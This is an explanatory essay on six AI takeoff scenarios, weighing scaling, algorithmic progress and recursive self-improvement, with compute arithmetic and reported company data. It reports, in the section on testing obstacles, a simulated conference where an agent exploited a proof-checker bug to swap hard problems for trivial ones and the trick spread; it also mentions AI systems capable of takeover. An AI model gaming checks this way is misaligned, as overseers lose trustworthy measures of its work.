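# Six scenarios for reaching superintelligence by scaling or recursive self-improvement, and whether the difference matters for forecasting

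## Takeoff, scaling and self-improvement: the six scenarios

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the transition from the first AI that transforms research or the economy to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. For example, if AI first tripled the pace of research in 2030 and superintelligence followed in 2033, the takeoff would have lasted three years. People have argued for decades about how takeoff might go, and for much of that time the two sides were called "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff".

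Raemon (2024), in *'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'*, criticised the first of those names. Raemon is the pen name of Raymond Arnold, whom *The LessWrong Team* lists as an organiser of LessWrong, the discussion site where the post appeared that September. The post argued that regulars used "slow" to mean smooth, while newcomers took it to mean that takeoff is far off or will take a long time. A smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sharp one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and that help adds up over years. An abrupt takeoff would probably mean that nobody had put AI to serious use in AI research until near the end.

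Raemon expected this only weakly, and on average. One commenter on the post replied that a smooth takeoff could still take longer if small gains did not compound until late. Another defended the old usage, arguing that nobody calls a Friday flight from Los Angeles to New York slower than a drive that began on Monday, even if the car gets there first. But Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and think they had time. The post proposed replacing the old terms with "smooth", for a takeoff in which capability follows a steady trend, and "sharp", for one in which it departs abruptly from the earlier trend.

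The six scenarios come from the comments under the post. One participant objected that neither word captured how long a takeoff lasts. In reply, a commenter doubted that the distinction mattered and, to show why, listed "a few worlds", six in all, that differ in how AI reaches superintelligence. The comment was informal and gave no probabilities or data, and the commenter ended by writing, "I updated towards being less confident while thinking about this." The list therefore carries little weight as a forecast, but it is useful because it brings together several routes that people usually argue about one at a time.

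### What "slow" and "fast" used to mean

The older terms, such as "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff", never had one meaning. In *Superintelligence*, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined them by duration: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), uses economic growth instead. It calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it does not. An economy growing at 3 percent a year needs about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented. If it ran its course in a few years, Bostrom's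 definition would class it as no faster than moderate. The old terms are still in use. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) treats "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" as two names for what many people in AI expect once AI gets better at improving itself.

Anyone with output figures can apply Christiano's test, and past growth has nearly always passed it. AI Impacts estimates that the only exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. (Estimates for those millennia are very rough.) But a takeoff could pass the test and still not feel slow to anyone. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case, in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at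 1, while AI output triples every year, from 1/81 to 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1 and then 3. Total output therefore grows by about 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent in successive years. The final year is the first in which output doubles. Over the four years before it, total output rises from 1.01 to 2, which becomes a full doubling if human output also grows a little. This just passes the test for a slow takeoff, although the economy goes from ordinary growth to doubling in a year within about five years.

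The wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists Christiano's "slow" takeoff as still including an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which better AI builds better AI. It cites Christiano's remark that such an explosion seemed very likely. Christiano disputed how much the world would change before the explosion.

### Scaling, better algorithms and self-improvement

Scaling means gaining capability by using more computing power and data with known methods, as when a developer trains the same kind of model on ten times as many chips and more text. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods that reach the same capability with less computing power, such as a new training recipe that matches last year's model with a third of the computation.

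Effective compute combines the two. It is the computing power that goes into training, multiplied by the efficiency that better algorithms have added:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer can raise effective compute thirtyfold by using ten times the computing power with methods three times as efficient, or three times the computing power with methods ten times as efficient.

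Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is AI doing part or all of the research that produces more capable AI. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as one AI system designing and creating a better one, which then does the same, and so on. It adds that RSI was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but AI companies are now starting to pursue it. As a small example of partial RSI, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. Writing code is one part of research, and full automation, in which AI also chooses the questions, runs the experiments and judges the results, would be a much larger step.

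It helps to think of RSI as a matter of degree. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a compilation of the competing usages, credits this view to the researcher Eric Drexler. His range runs from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself, with outside help contributing very little. People have always used technology to make more technology, so the question for any given year is how far AI research has moved along that range.

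### The six routes

In Scenario 1, scaling alone produces superintelligence. Developers keep adding computing power and data, and capability keeps rising along the same smooth curve, without any RSI. In the strict sense, this can no longer happen, because AI already does part of the development work at one leading company. It could still happen in a looser sense, if AI's help makes no noticeable difference to the pace.

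Scenario 2 has the same smooth curve, driven by a mix of scaling, algorithmic progress and recursive self-improvement. The share each contributes shifts over time, and self-improvement need not begin on a particular date.

Scenario 3 starts with the smooth-looking progress of recent years. Then "RSI or similar" suddenly and dramatically changes the shape of the curve.

Scenario 4 also begins with smooth scaling, and RSI again takes over, but here it just continues the curve, and "not very quickly". The list's author added that the curve might level off before picking up again, as in an S-curve. A technology follows an S-curve when it improves rapidly and then slows as it nears the limits of its method. It is unclear whether "not very quickly" means the old pace or a slower one, and the two would feel quite different to people living through them.

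The remaining two scenarios are alternative histories in which AI had not been advancing smoothly before RSI began. In Scenario 5, RSI then takes off abruptly, within days or months, an idea much older than today's language models. In Scenario 6, RSI starts the growth, which proceeds at about the pace the real world has seen. Because real AI has already scaled smoothly for years, only Scenarios 1 to 4 could still happen.

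The scenarios on the list thus differ in three ways at once. A "bend" in the table is a lasting change in the growth rate of whatever capability measure is plotted.

| Scenario | What drives growth | Does the curve bend? | Did smooth scaling come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaling alone | No | Yes, and it continues to the end |
| 2 | Scaling, algorithmic progress and RSI together | No | Yes, as part of the mix |
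| 3 | Scaling, then RSI or something like it | Yes, suddenly and upwards | Yes |
| 4 | Scaling, then RSI | Not sharply upwards; perhaps a flat stretch, then a recovery | Yes |
| 5 | RSI | Yes, abruptly, within days or months | No |
| 6 | RSI | Only at the start, up to about today's pace | No |

Most pairs of scenarios differ in more than one column, so it is easy to credit the wrong cause. Someone who finds Scenario 3 more alarming than Scenario 1, for example, might blame RSI when the cause is the sudden change of pace. Comparing Scenarios 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the driver, since the curve looks the same in both. Comparing Scenarios 3 and 4 comes close to isolating the effect of the bend in the curve, since in both RSI takes over after a period of smooth scaling.

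### Combinations the list leaves out

In every scenario on the list that has a sharp change, RSI or something like it is the cause. A sharp jump without RSI is also conceivable. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay about the researcher Tom Davidson's work, describes one in which a single key insight turns AI from a brute-force pattern matcher into something truly intelligent, and capability jumps directly from far below human level to human level or beyond. Humans could have that insight unaided. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of abrupt takeoff, proposed RSI as its mechanism but later suggested that it was not necessary, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. The words "or similar" in Scenario 3 may have been meant to cover such cases, but they do so very loosely.

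A jump of this kind also differs from a lasting change in the growth rate. Katja Grace, an AI forecaster quoted in the same compilation, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. An insight might deliver ten years of progress in one year and leave the growth rate afterwards unchanged. Self-improvement that feeds on itself would instead keep raising the growth rate. An observer would have trouble telling the two apart just after the event, but a forecast for the following year would depend on which had happened.

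Gradual acceleration also has no clear place in the list, and this is probably the more serious gap. The Davidson essay describes a takeoff in which AI does a growing share of the research. The early stages take slightly less time than one would naively expect, and the later stages take much less because AI is doing most of the work by then. Progress speeds up throughout, without a sudden jump. This fits Scenario 2 if "smooth" means "without sudden changes", but it is closer to Scenario 3 if "smooth" means "at a steady growth rate", since extrapolating the old rate would give a badly wrong forecast by the end.

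None of the six scenarios starts without smooth scaling and has humans discover it later. Yet a participant in the same thread said it would have been natural in 2000 to predict that somebody would eventually find a method that improves with scale, and that this method would then reach superintelligence.

The list also omits who would be ahead, so any of the six curves could describe one company or a whole industry. The wiki table of takeoff views has a column for whether one project would suddenly have far more advanced AI than everyone else combined, and another for whether it could turn its lead into decisive power over the rest. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed on these questions. Hanson expected AI to make the economy double within months but doubted that any single project would get ahead of the others.

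Finally, the list does not specify what the curve measures. Christiano's test uses world output, while people who speak of smooth scaling usually mean scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A commenter on Raemon's post pointed out that steady gains on a benchmark do not show at what score AI becomes transformative for the economy or for technology. If AI becomes transformative only when it is close to superintelligence, benchmark scores could follow Scenario 1 exactly while world output stayed near its old trend and then rose sharply.

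## Smoothness or duration: the argument over what the list shows

The six-scenario list was part of an argument. Under Raemon's post, a participant had objected that "smooth" and "sharp" miss the key concept of takeoff duration. The objector was tempted to say "long duration" and "short duration" takeoffs instead, but admitted that the phrases were clumsy. The list's author reacted to any scenario that looked smooth with "yep, that was a smooth takeoff", whatever had driven it.

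Later in the same comment, the author conceded that duration might be a key variable, but suggested that people could already express it by combining two familiar labels, as in "smooth takeoff/long timelines". ("Timelines" here means how far away advanced AI is from today.) Both sides therefore accept that duration matters. They disagree about whether knowing how smooth a takeoff is and roughly when it comes is enough to work out how long it lasts.

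### Smooth, short and far away

The reply to the list was a counterexample. In this hypothetical case, scaling works all the way to superintelligence, as in Scenario 1, but timelines are long because it needs a training run of 10^34 arithmetic operations. Early transformative AI needs 3 × 10^33 operations. Superintelligence then takes only about 3.3 times as much computing power, and in the reply's example it arrives a year later.

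The arithmetic is simple. If training compute grows by a factor g every year, and superintelligence needs F times as much compute as early transformative AI, then

takeoff duration in years = ln F / ln g

With F at 3.3 and compute growing fourfold a year, the takeoff lasts about 0.87 years, or ten and a half months. The same formula gives the wait before takeoff. If we start, for illustration, from a training run of 10^27 operations, compute has to grow three-million-fold to reach 3 × 10^33, which takes almost 11 years at the same pace. If compute only doubled each year, the wait would be about 21 years and the takeoff 1.7. Changing the growth rate lengthens or shortens both periods by the same proportion. The takeoff's share of the total time depends on how close together the two thresholds are, which can't be inferred from the smoothness of the curve or the date of arrival.

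This shows that the objector is right as a matter of logic. But how likely such a takeoff is depends on F, and 3.3 was only a number chosen for the example. A comment under *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about abrupt takeoff, roughly estimates a similar quantity using AlphaZero, a program that plays Go. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured on the spread of human players, for every tenfold increase in compute. The commenter placed a skilled human about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system about 7.5 above it, and estimated that crossing the gap would take 30 to 300 times more compute. But the commenter expected a weaker return in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, around the point where AI matches the best humans. If that return held across the whole gap, F would be about 40,000.

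| Compute for superintelligence relative to early transformative AI | Duration if compute doubles yearly | Duration if it grows fourfold | Duration if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 1.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 30 times | 4.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 300 times | 8.2 years | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 40,000 times | 15.3 years | 7.6 years | 4.6 years |

Effective compute would grow tenfold a year if computing power grew fourfold and better algorithms added a factor of 2.5. Every entry describes a perfectly smooth takeoff, but the durations range from six months to fifteen years. The larger factors are very uncertain, since Go is a narrow game and a skilled human is a different starting point from a transformative AI. But they suggest that the one-year takeoff in the reply depends heavily on its small value of F.

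The growth rate need not stay constant either. According to the reply, compute might be growing quickly at the crucial time because training would still be fairly cheap, perhaps under $100 billion. This fits badly with the original example, where timelines are long because training needs so much compute. By the time a developer could afford a run that large, spending would probably have little room left to grow quickly, so the takeoff would take longer too.

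Davidson's estimates point the same way. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines takeoff as the period between AI that can do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that can do all of them. Assuming a median training requirement of 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, Davidson gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 30 percent chance that it lasts less than three. Cutting the requirement to about 10^31 raised those chances to 40 and 70 percent. Short timelines and short takeoffs therefore tend to go together, which gives the list's author some excuse for treating duration as implied, but even the higher requirement left a 10 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

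A sharp takeoff can also be long. Suppose AI first triples the pace of research in 2028, the curve bends suddenly in 2032 and superintelligence arrives in 2033. This is Scenario 3 with a five-year takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines discontinuity separately from duration. It reserves "discontinuous" for a jump in capability or in its rate of growth, and counts a single accelerating trend as continuous even if very little time passes between powerful AI and extremely powerful AI.

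It is useful to know both how smooth a takeoff will be and how long it will last, because each affects safety differently. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, without fully endorsing it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as humans across the board.) A long takeoff gives governments time to draft rules and lets researchers experiment on very powerful systems before the most powerful ones exist. Continuity makes capabilities less likely to leap past existing safety measures, and it lets developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. They could still do this in a fairly quick takeoff. Someone told only that a takeoff will be smooth would know that developers might be able to work this way, but not whether they would have six months or ten years to do it.

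### Six properties that can vary separately

The objector wanted to distinguish six properties, the first of which was duration. The objector also cared about how long a narrower period would last, from AI that triples the labour going into research and development to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete.

The second property is how long AI has large effects on the world, such as much faster economic growth, before superintelligence arrives. This can differ a great deal from the first. The objector did not expect world output to grow by even 25 percent a year before very superhuman AI, if timelines are short, software improvements alone are enough for an intelligence explosion and nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo likewise argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is overrated as a measure of takeoff and that AI might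 take over before growth accelerates.

The third property is whether software is enough. If AI can keep improving by rewriting its own methods on existing chips, takeoff can happen faster than anyone can build factories and power plants. If AI also has to improve hardware and energy supply, takeoff is slower and more visible. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* works through both cases for a world in which AI can do all the intellectual work of science by mid-2028. It measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself through software within months while physical technology barely moves, and then centuries of progress arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop requires automating the whole physical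 supply chain, so the change takes years. A note adds that on the fast view AI's cognitive abilities would still rise smoothly, though rapidly, from 2026 through 2029. People inside the AI companies could therefore see smooth progress during a takeoff that seems sudden to everyone else.

Smoothness in the objector's sense depends on whether progress comes from many small innovations and steady increases in scale or from a few large ones. Progress can be smooth in this sense without having the fifth property, predictability, because the pace of small steps can vary from year to year. For example, if developers triple their compute one year and raise it by a fifth the next, capability never jumps, but the first year's trend is a poor predictor of the second year's result.

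The sixth property, "tunability", is whether developers can make models at every intermediate level of capability, say by training with a little less compute. The objector called this a very weak property, meaning that little has to be true for it to hold, but noted that some people doubt it holds. Tunability matters for testing because researchers could use a model slightly weaker than a dangerous one to spot problems in advance.

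The table scores the six scenarios on these properties. The scores are inferences from descriptions of a line or two each, and "open" means the scenario fits either answer.

| Scenario | Takeoff duration | Large economic effect first? | Software alone? | Smooth? | Predictable? | Models at every level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Open | Does not arise without RSI | Yes | Yes, if compute grows steadily | Probably |
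| 2 | Open | Open | Open | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| 3 | Open, but probably short after the bend | Open | Open | No | Not the date of the bend | Open |
| 4 | Probably long | Probably | Open | Mostly | Partly, given a possible flat stretch | Probably |
| 5 | Probably days or months | Probably not | Almost certainly | No | No | Open |
| 6 | Open | Open | Open | Yes, once growth begins | Only once growth begins | Open |

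Scenario 5 is the only one that specifies a duration, and that duration determines most of its other entries. For instance, nobody can build a chip factory in days, so the improvement would have to come from software. Scenarios 1 and 2, which the list's author would most readily call smooth, leave both duration and economic effect open. The objection is most convincing here because duration was the objector's key concept.

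Even so, the properties are not independent, as the objector acknowledged. A very short takeoff leaves the economy little time to respond, and a takeoff that needs new hardware will usually be longer and more visible. Six yes-or-no properties give 64 possible combinations, but far fewer are plausible.

### Rival ways of dividing takeoffs

Others in the discussion wanted different labels. Raemon had been willing to replace "smooth" and "sharp" with "soft" and "hard", but those terms already had other meanings. LessWrong's wiki article *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff by its length, as self-improvement over years or decades. One participant had always understood "soft" to mean that ordinary people would have time to follow events and keep some control.

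Another proposal classified takeoffs by where progress happens. In an "external" takeoff, AI advances through the wider economy and research community, while in an "internal" one, AI systems improve themselves through an opaque process. The proposer pointed out that even the most abrupt self-improvement is incremental from the AI's own point of view, and that the real difference is that almost nothing outside the AI still contributes. Like Drexler's range, this distinction separates an AI that helps thousands of human researchers from one that works alone, whereas "RSI" in the list covers both. The proposer, too, suspected that the cases form a continuum. One objection was that the terms assumed too much about the mechanism, which might not prove decisive.

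A related suggestion, also made under Raemon's post, was to distinguish "economic" from "atomic" takeoff. "Atomic" means that AI does something physically transformative, such as releasing a super-virus or disabling every computer chip outside its control. On this account, Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an atomic takeoff eventually. Christiano thinks rapid economic growth will probably come first, while Yudkowsky thinks it may or may not. The six scenarios don't specify which comes first, and either order is possible in any of the smooth ones.

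The researcher Richard Ngo preferred to classify takeoffs by who takes part, on a spectrum from concentrated (one organisation in one country) to distributed (many organisations and countries). Matthew Barnett (2024), who quotes Ngo in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, found these terms too vague and distinguished between the development of models, the provision of AI services, and control over what the models do. A few companies might develop all the leading models but license them to many firms that run them for millions of users, who decide what the models do. In October 2024 Barnett judged that development was becoming concentrated, that service provision was probably consolidating too, and that control was still spread widely among users.

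A commenter replied that whoever holds the models and hardware could cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and expected them to do so. The answer under the post was that providers depend on their customers' money, much as Amazon depends on the people who rent its servers, and that contracts and law could also bind them. This is reasonable under ordinary business conditions but less reassuring in a short takeoff, when a provider might earn more by using its AI for research than by renting it out, and might reach superintelligence before any court could act. How much concentration matters therefore depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts.

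The most thorough criticism in the thread was that all these pairs give a yes-or-no answer to a question that should be answered with a number. "Slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The critic proposed naming a starting point and an end point and estimating the time between them. One participant did something similar, estimating that three successive stretches of the curve would take 1.5, 1 and 0.5 years, starting in mid-2024. A friend's estimates were 4, 2 and 0.1 years. Davidson's work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also defined its start and end points fairly exactly. Under its definition, AI can "readily automate" a task only if it is capable enough and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace every human doing it. The 20 percent of tasks at the starting point is weighted by the tasks' economic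 value in 2020.

The critic preferred an interval that starts at "wakeup", when AI becomes capable enough for senior government officials to take superintelligence seriously. It ends with the first set of AI systems that could together take over the world if they wanted to. The interval is meant for planning, because governments might take unprecedented action during it. The critic admitted that both ends are vague, and they depend on who is in office and how well institutions could fight back, as well as on AI. The choice of end points can also change the answer a great deal. Suppose AI first triples research labour in 2028, officials wake up in 2030, AI becomes capable of taking over in 2031 and superintelligence follows in 2032. The objector would call this a four-year takeoff, but by the critic's measure governments would have one year.

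## The case that growth stays smooth

Scenarios 1, 2 and 4 all predict a curve with no sharp upward bend, but for different reasons. In Scenario 1, computing power drives all the growth. In Scenario 2, so many factors raise capability that none of them stands out. In Scenario 4, AI takes over the research, but progress has become so hard that the extra effort only keeps growth on its existing curve. Evidence for one scenario can therefore count against another. For example, if AI already does much of the research, that supports Scenarios 2 and 4 and counts against Scenario 1.

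### What scaling alone would need

Scaling has the best record of any method in AI. Performance has often improved along predictable curves as developers used more computing power, more data and larger models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes scaling as the only route with enough history to fit a forecasting model. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, and spending on them grows about 2.5-fold.

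Scaling might lead to superintelligence without producing a smarter model. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that together they would amount to superintelligence. If computing power grows fourfold each year, it increases about a millionfold in a decade, so a company that could run a thousand such systems at the start could run a billion at the end.

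But with known methods alone, progress would soon fall below its present pace. Computing power grows about fourfold a year and better algorithms add a factor of about 3, so effective compute grows roughly twelvefold. Genewein and colleagues multiply slightly different figures to get 11.25 and round down to 10. Without new algorithms, developers would have to increase computing power twelvefold every year to keep up. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that an advance the size of one GPT generation has recently taken about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. That increase takes 2.8 years at twelvefold annual growth and five years at fourfold growth.

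Over those five years, spending would have to rise about 130-fold, even with better chips providing about 7.6 times as much computing power per dollar. If a training run cost $1 billion at the start, the next generation would cost $130 billion and the one after that $17 trillion, more than half of what the US economy produces in a year. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on why his company can't buy $1 trillion of computing power a year in 2027. He says the company would go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or arrived a year late.

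Developers also need the chips, electricity and sites that the money is meant to buy. Larger clusters spend more of their time moving data between memory and processors and between machines, so twice as many chips may do less than twice as much useful work.

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text for training will run out later this decade. Models that train naively on their own output tend to stop improving or get worse. A more promising method is to let a model use extra computation on its answers and train the next model on the best of them, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. Genewein and colleagues count this as a form of recursive improvement, so solving the data shortage this way falls outside the strict version of Scenario 1.

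AI's part in everyday research is an even bigger problem for the scenario. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how much of its own work AI does, says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Whether this already counts as RSI depends on the definition. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities to better AI, while others reserve it for strong feedback. Under either definition, only the looser version of Scenario 1 remains possible, in which AI's help is too slight to notice, and even that is in doubt at Anthropic. *Does it really matter if there's an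 intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes a later METR report's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

### Many inputs at once

Scenario 2 is consistent with all of this, because in it AI is one contributor among several. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each input can be given a share of the total. On the Google DeepMind figures, better chips account for about 17 percent of the growth in effective compute, spending for 38 percent and algorithms for 45 percent. If AI's help raised algorithmic gains from 3 to 3.3 times a year, effective compute would grow about 12.4 times a year instead of 11.25, and the line on a logarithmic chart would be only 4 percent steeper. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 6 times a year, so nobody would notice a change this small.

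AI's contribution to AI research has no obvious starting date either. Researchers were using automated searches for network designs, automated tuning of training settings and AI help with chip layouts before AI could write much of their code. Genewein and colleagues compare the ways AI can improve itself with human evolution. In "genetic" improvement, AI writes better code and designs for its successors. In "memetic" improvement, it produces tools, proofs and worked answers that later systems can reuse or learn from. In "cooperative" improvement, agents specialise, and the resources they save support more agents. These three kinds of improvement may well mature years apart, which would spread out their effect on growth.

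Genewein and colleagues expect four routes to superintelligence to run in parallel. The table pairs each route with the obstacles they discuss that seem most relevant.

| Route | How it works | Main obstacles | What might overcome them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, more data, larger models | Shortages of text, money, energy and chips | AI-generated data, revenue from AI, greater efficiency |
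| New paradigms | Different architectures or training methods | Breakthroughs are unpredictable, and ideas may get harder to find | AI that helps with research |
| Collectives of agents | Many AIs divide up the work | Coordination is costly, and copies of one model may think alike | Specialisation and very fast communication |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research | Experiments take time, and superhuman ability is hard to test | AI-made tests and better-chosen experiments |

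The best reason to expect smooth growth from this mixture is that developers can switch between routes. If scaling reaches a limit, they will probably put more effort into new paradigms. If training text runs out, they can pay for simulated environments instead. With several routes available, progress is unlikely to stop completely, and an advance on one route is less likely to double the overall pace.

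The routes don't succeed or fail independently, which weakens this argument. All four need computing power, so a collapse in investment would hurt them all. Progress on one route may also help the others, so that their gains compound. Recursive improvement could make growth less smooth still. Genewein and colleagues say it could, in principle, produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Scenario 2 therefore requires the obstacles to grow about as fast as the routes reinforce one another.

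Testing is one obstacle that could slow several routes at once. Developers can't improve a system reliably unless they can tell which version is better, and that gets harder once AI outperforms the people checking it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected and staged a boycott. A self-improvement loop that relied on such a checker would get better at cheating.

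Another possible obstacle is that models trained on human ideas can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a model that had read only pre-Newtonian science would be highly unlikely ever to arrive at general relativity, but this is only a thought experiment. They add that large AI collectives might still surpass humanity even if each member stayed near human level.

### When self-improvement only keeps the pace

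In Scenario 4, RSI does take over, and the curve still doesn't turn sharply upwards. Suppose effective compute grows 12 times a year, with a factor of 4 from computing power and 3 from algorithms. Then money or electricity runs short, and computing power only doubles each year. To stay on the curve, algorithms have to improve 12 / 2 = 6 times a year. Because growth compounds, the right comparison is between logarithms:

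ln 6 / ln 3 = 1.79 / 1.10 = 1.63

Algorithmic progress therefore has to run 63 percent faster than before.

| Case | Computing power, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 2.8 |
| Slowdown, no extra help from AI | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 3.9 |
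| Slowdown, AI makes up part of the loss | 2 times | 4.5 times | 9 times | 3.1 |
| Slowdown, AI makes up all of it | 2 times | 6 times | 12 times | 2.8 |
| Spending stops growing, AI makes up all of it | 1.5 times | 8 times | 12 times | 2.8 |

If AI supplies all of the extra 63 percent, the capability curve would look unchanged, even though effective compute after three years would be an eighth as large without RSI. If AI makes up only part of the loss, progress continues "not very quickly", in the words of the original list.

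This requires a coincidence, since nothing forces AI's contribution to match the shortfall. Slower growth in computing power also leaves researchers with fewer chips for experiments than they would otherwise have, just when they need better algorithms. But the match doesn't have to be exact, because nobody measures the curve precisely enough to distinguish growth of 11 times a year from 13. Some evidence also suggests that AI is already making up for rising difficulty. Naam (2026) says in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that Anthropic gives stronger AI models much of the credit for keeping progress at its present speed.

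The flat stretch that Scenario 4 allows for could come from a gap between methods. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes progress in language models as a series of waves. Very large models arrived in 2023, and by 2025 models were using more computation on each answer. In 2026, Lambert expected another big step from using AI to polish the whole development process. Each wave feels exponential at first and then fades. The overall curve stays smooth unless the next wave starts late, in which case it levels off for a while. Technologik doubts that today's systems can invent new paradigms as well as they exploit existing ones, and expects people and AI to find the next ones together.

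### Why AI's help might not compound

Lambert uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement" to mean that AI becomes central to its own development, but friction reduces the gain from each round. Runaway gains would require AI to keep building its successors, each improvement to exceed the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Naam reaches a similar conclusion, mostly from figures OpenAI has released about its own research.

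Lambert's main argument is that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. During his doctorate, "AutoML" was supposed to automate the design of AI models, but it never changed his job. The best reply comes from Anthropic, which points out that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In one of its experiments, agents worked on the open safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. However, much as Lambert would have predicted, people had chosen both the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

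Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. This suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but they still fell well short of researchers' good choices. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

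Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data on the length of tasks that AI can finish without help with extrapolations from public benchmarks. The extrapolations suggested that the best models in September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure OpenAI found in its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink but remain large, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

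Against this, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Claude also judged the results, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. The time saved on short tasks can add up to a lot if people can check the work quickly.

That leads to a problem with adding more agents. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a great deal from three or four, that some people can use 30 or 40, and that hardly anyone could find useful work for 300 or 400 every day. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

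overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If 95 percent of the work goes ten times faster, the whole process speeds up 6.9 times. Even if that 95 percent took no time at all, the process would be only 20 times faster. AI might eventually take over the supervision too, which would raise that limit. Amdahl's law is a good argument against endless acceleration, but it still allows a 6.9-fold speed-up, which is hardly a smooth continuation.

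Naam's figures suggest that the actual gains have been much smaller. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held throughout, each doubling in tokens brought about 7 percent more experiments. Counting experiments could miss some of the benefit, since better-chosen experiments teach researchers more. Naam also argues that large groups of agents mostly add speed and help less with harder problems. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. This is a serious challenge to Naam's view, but a single success can't show how much a smaller group would have achieved.

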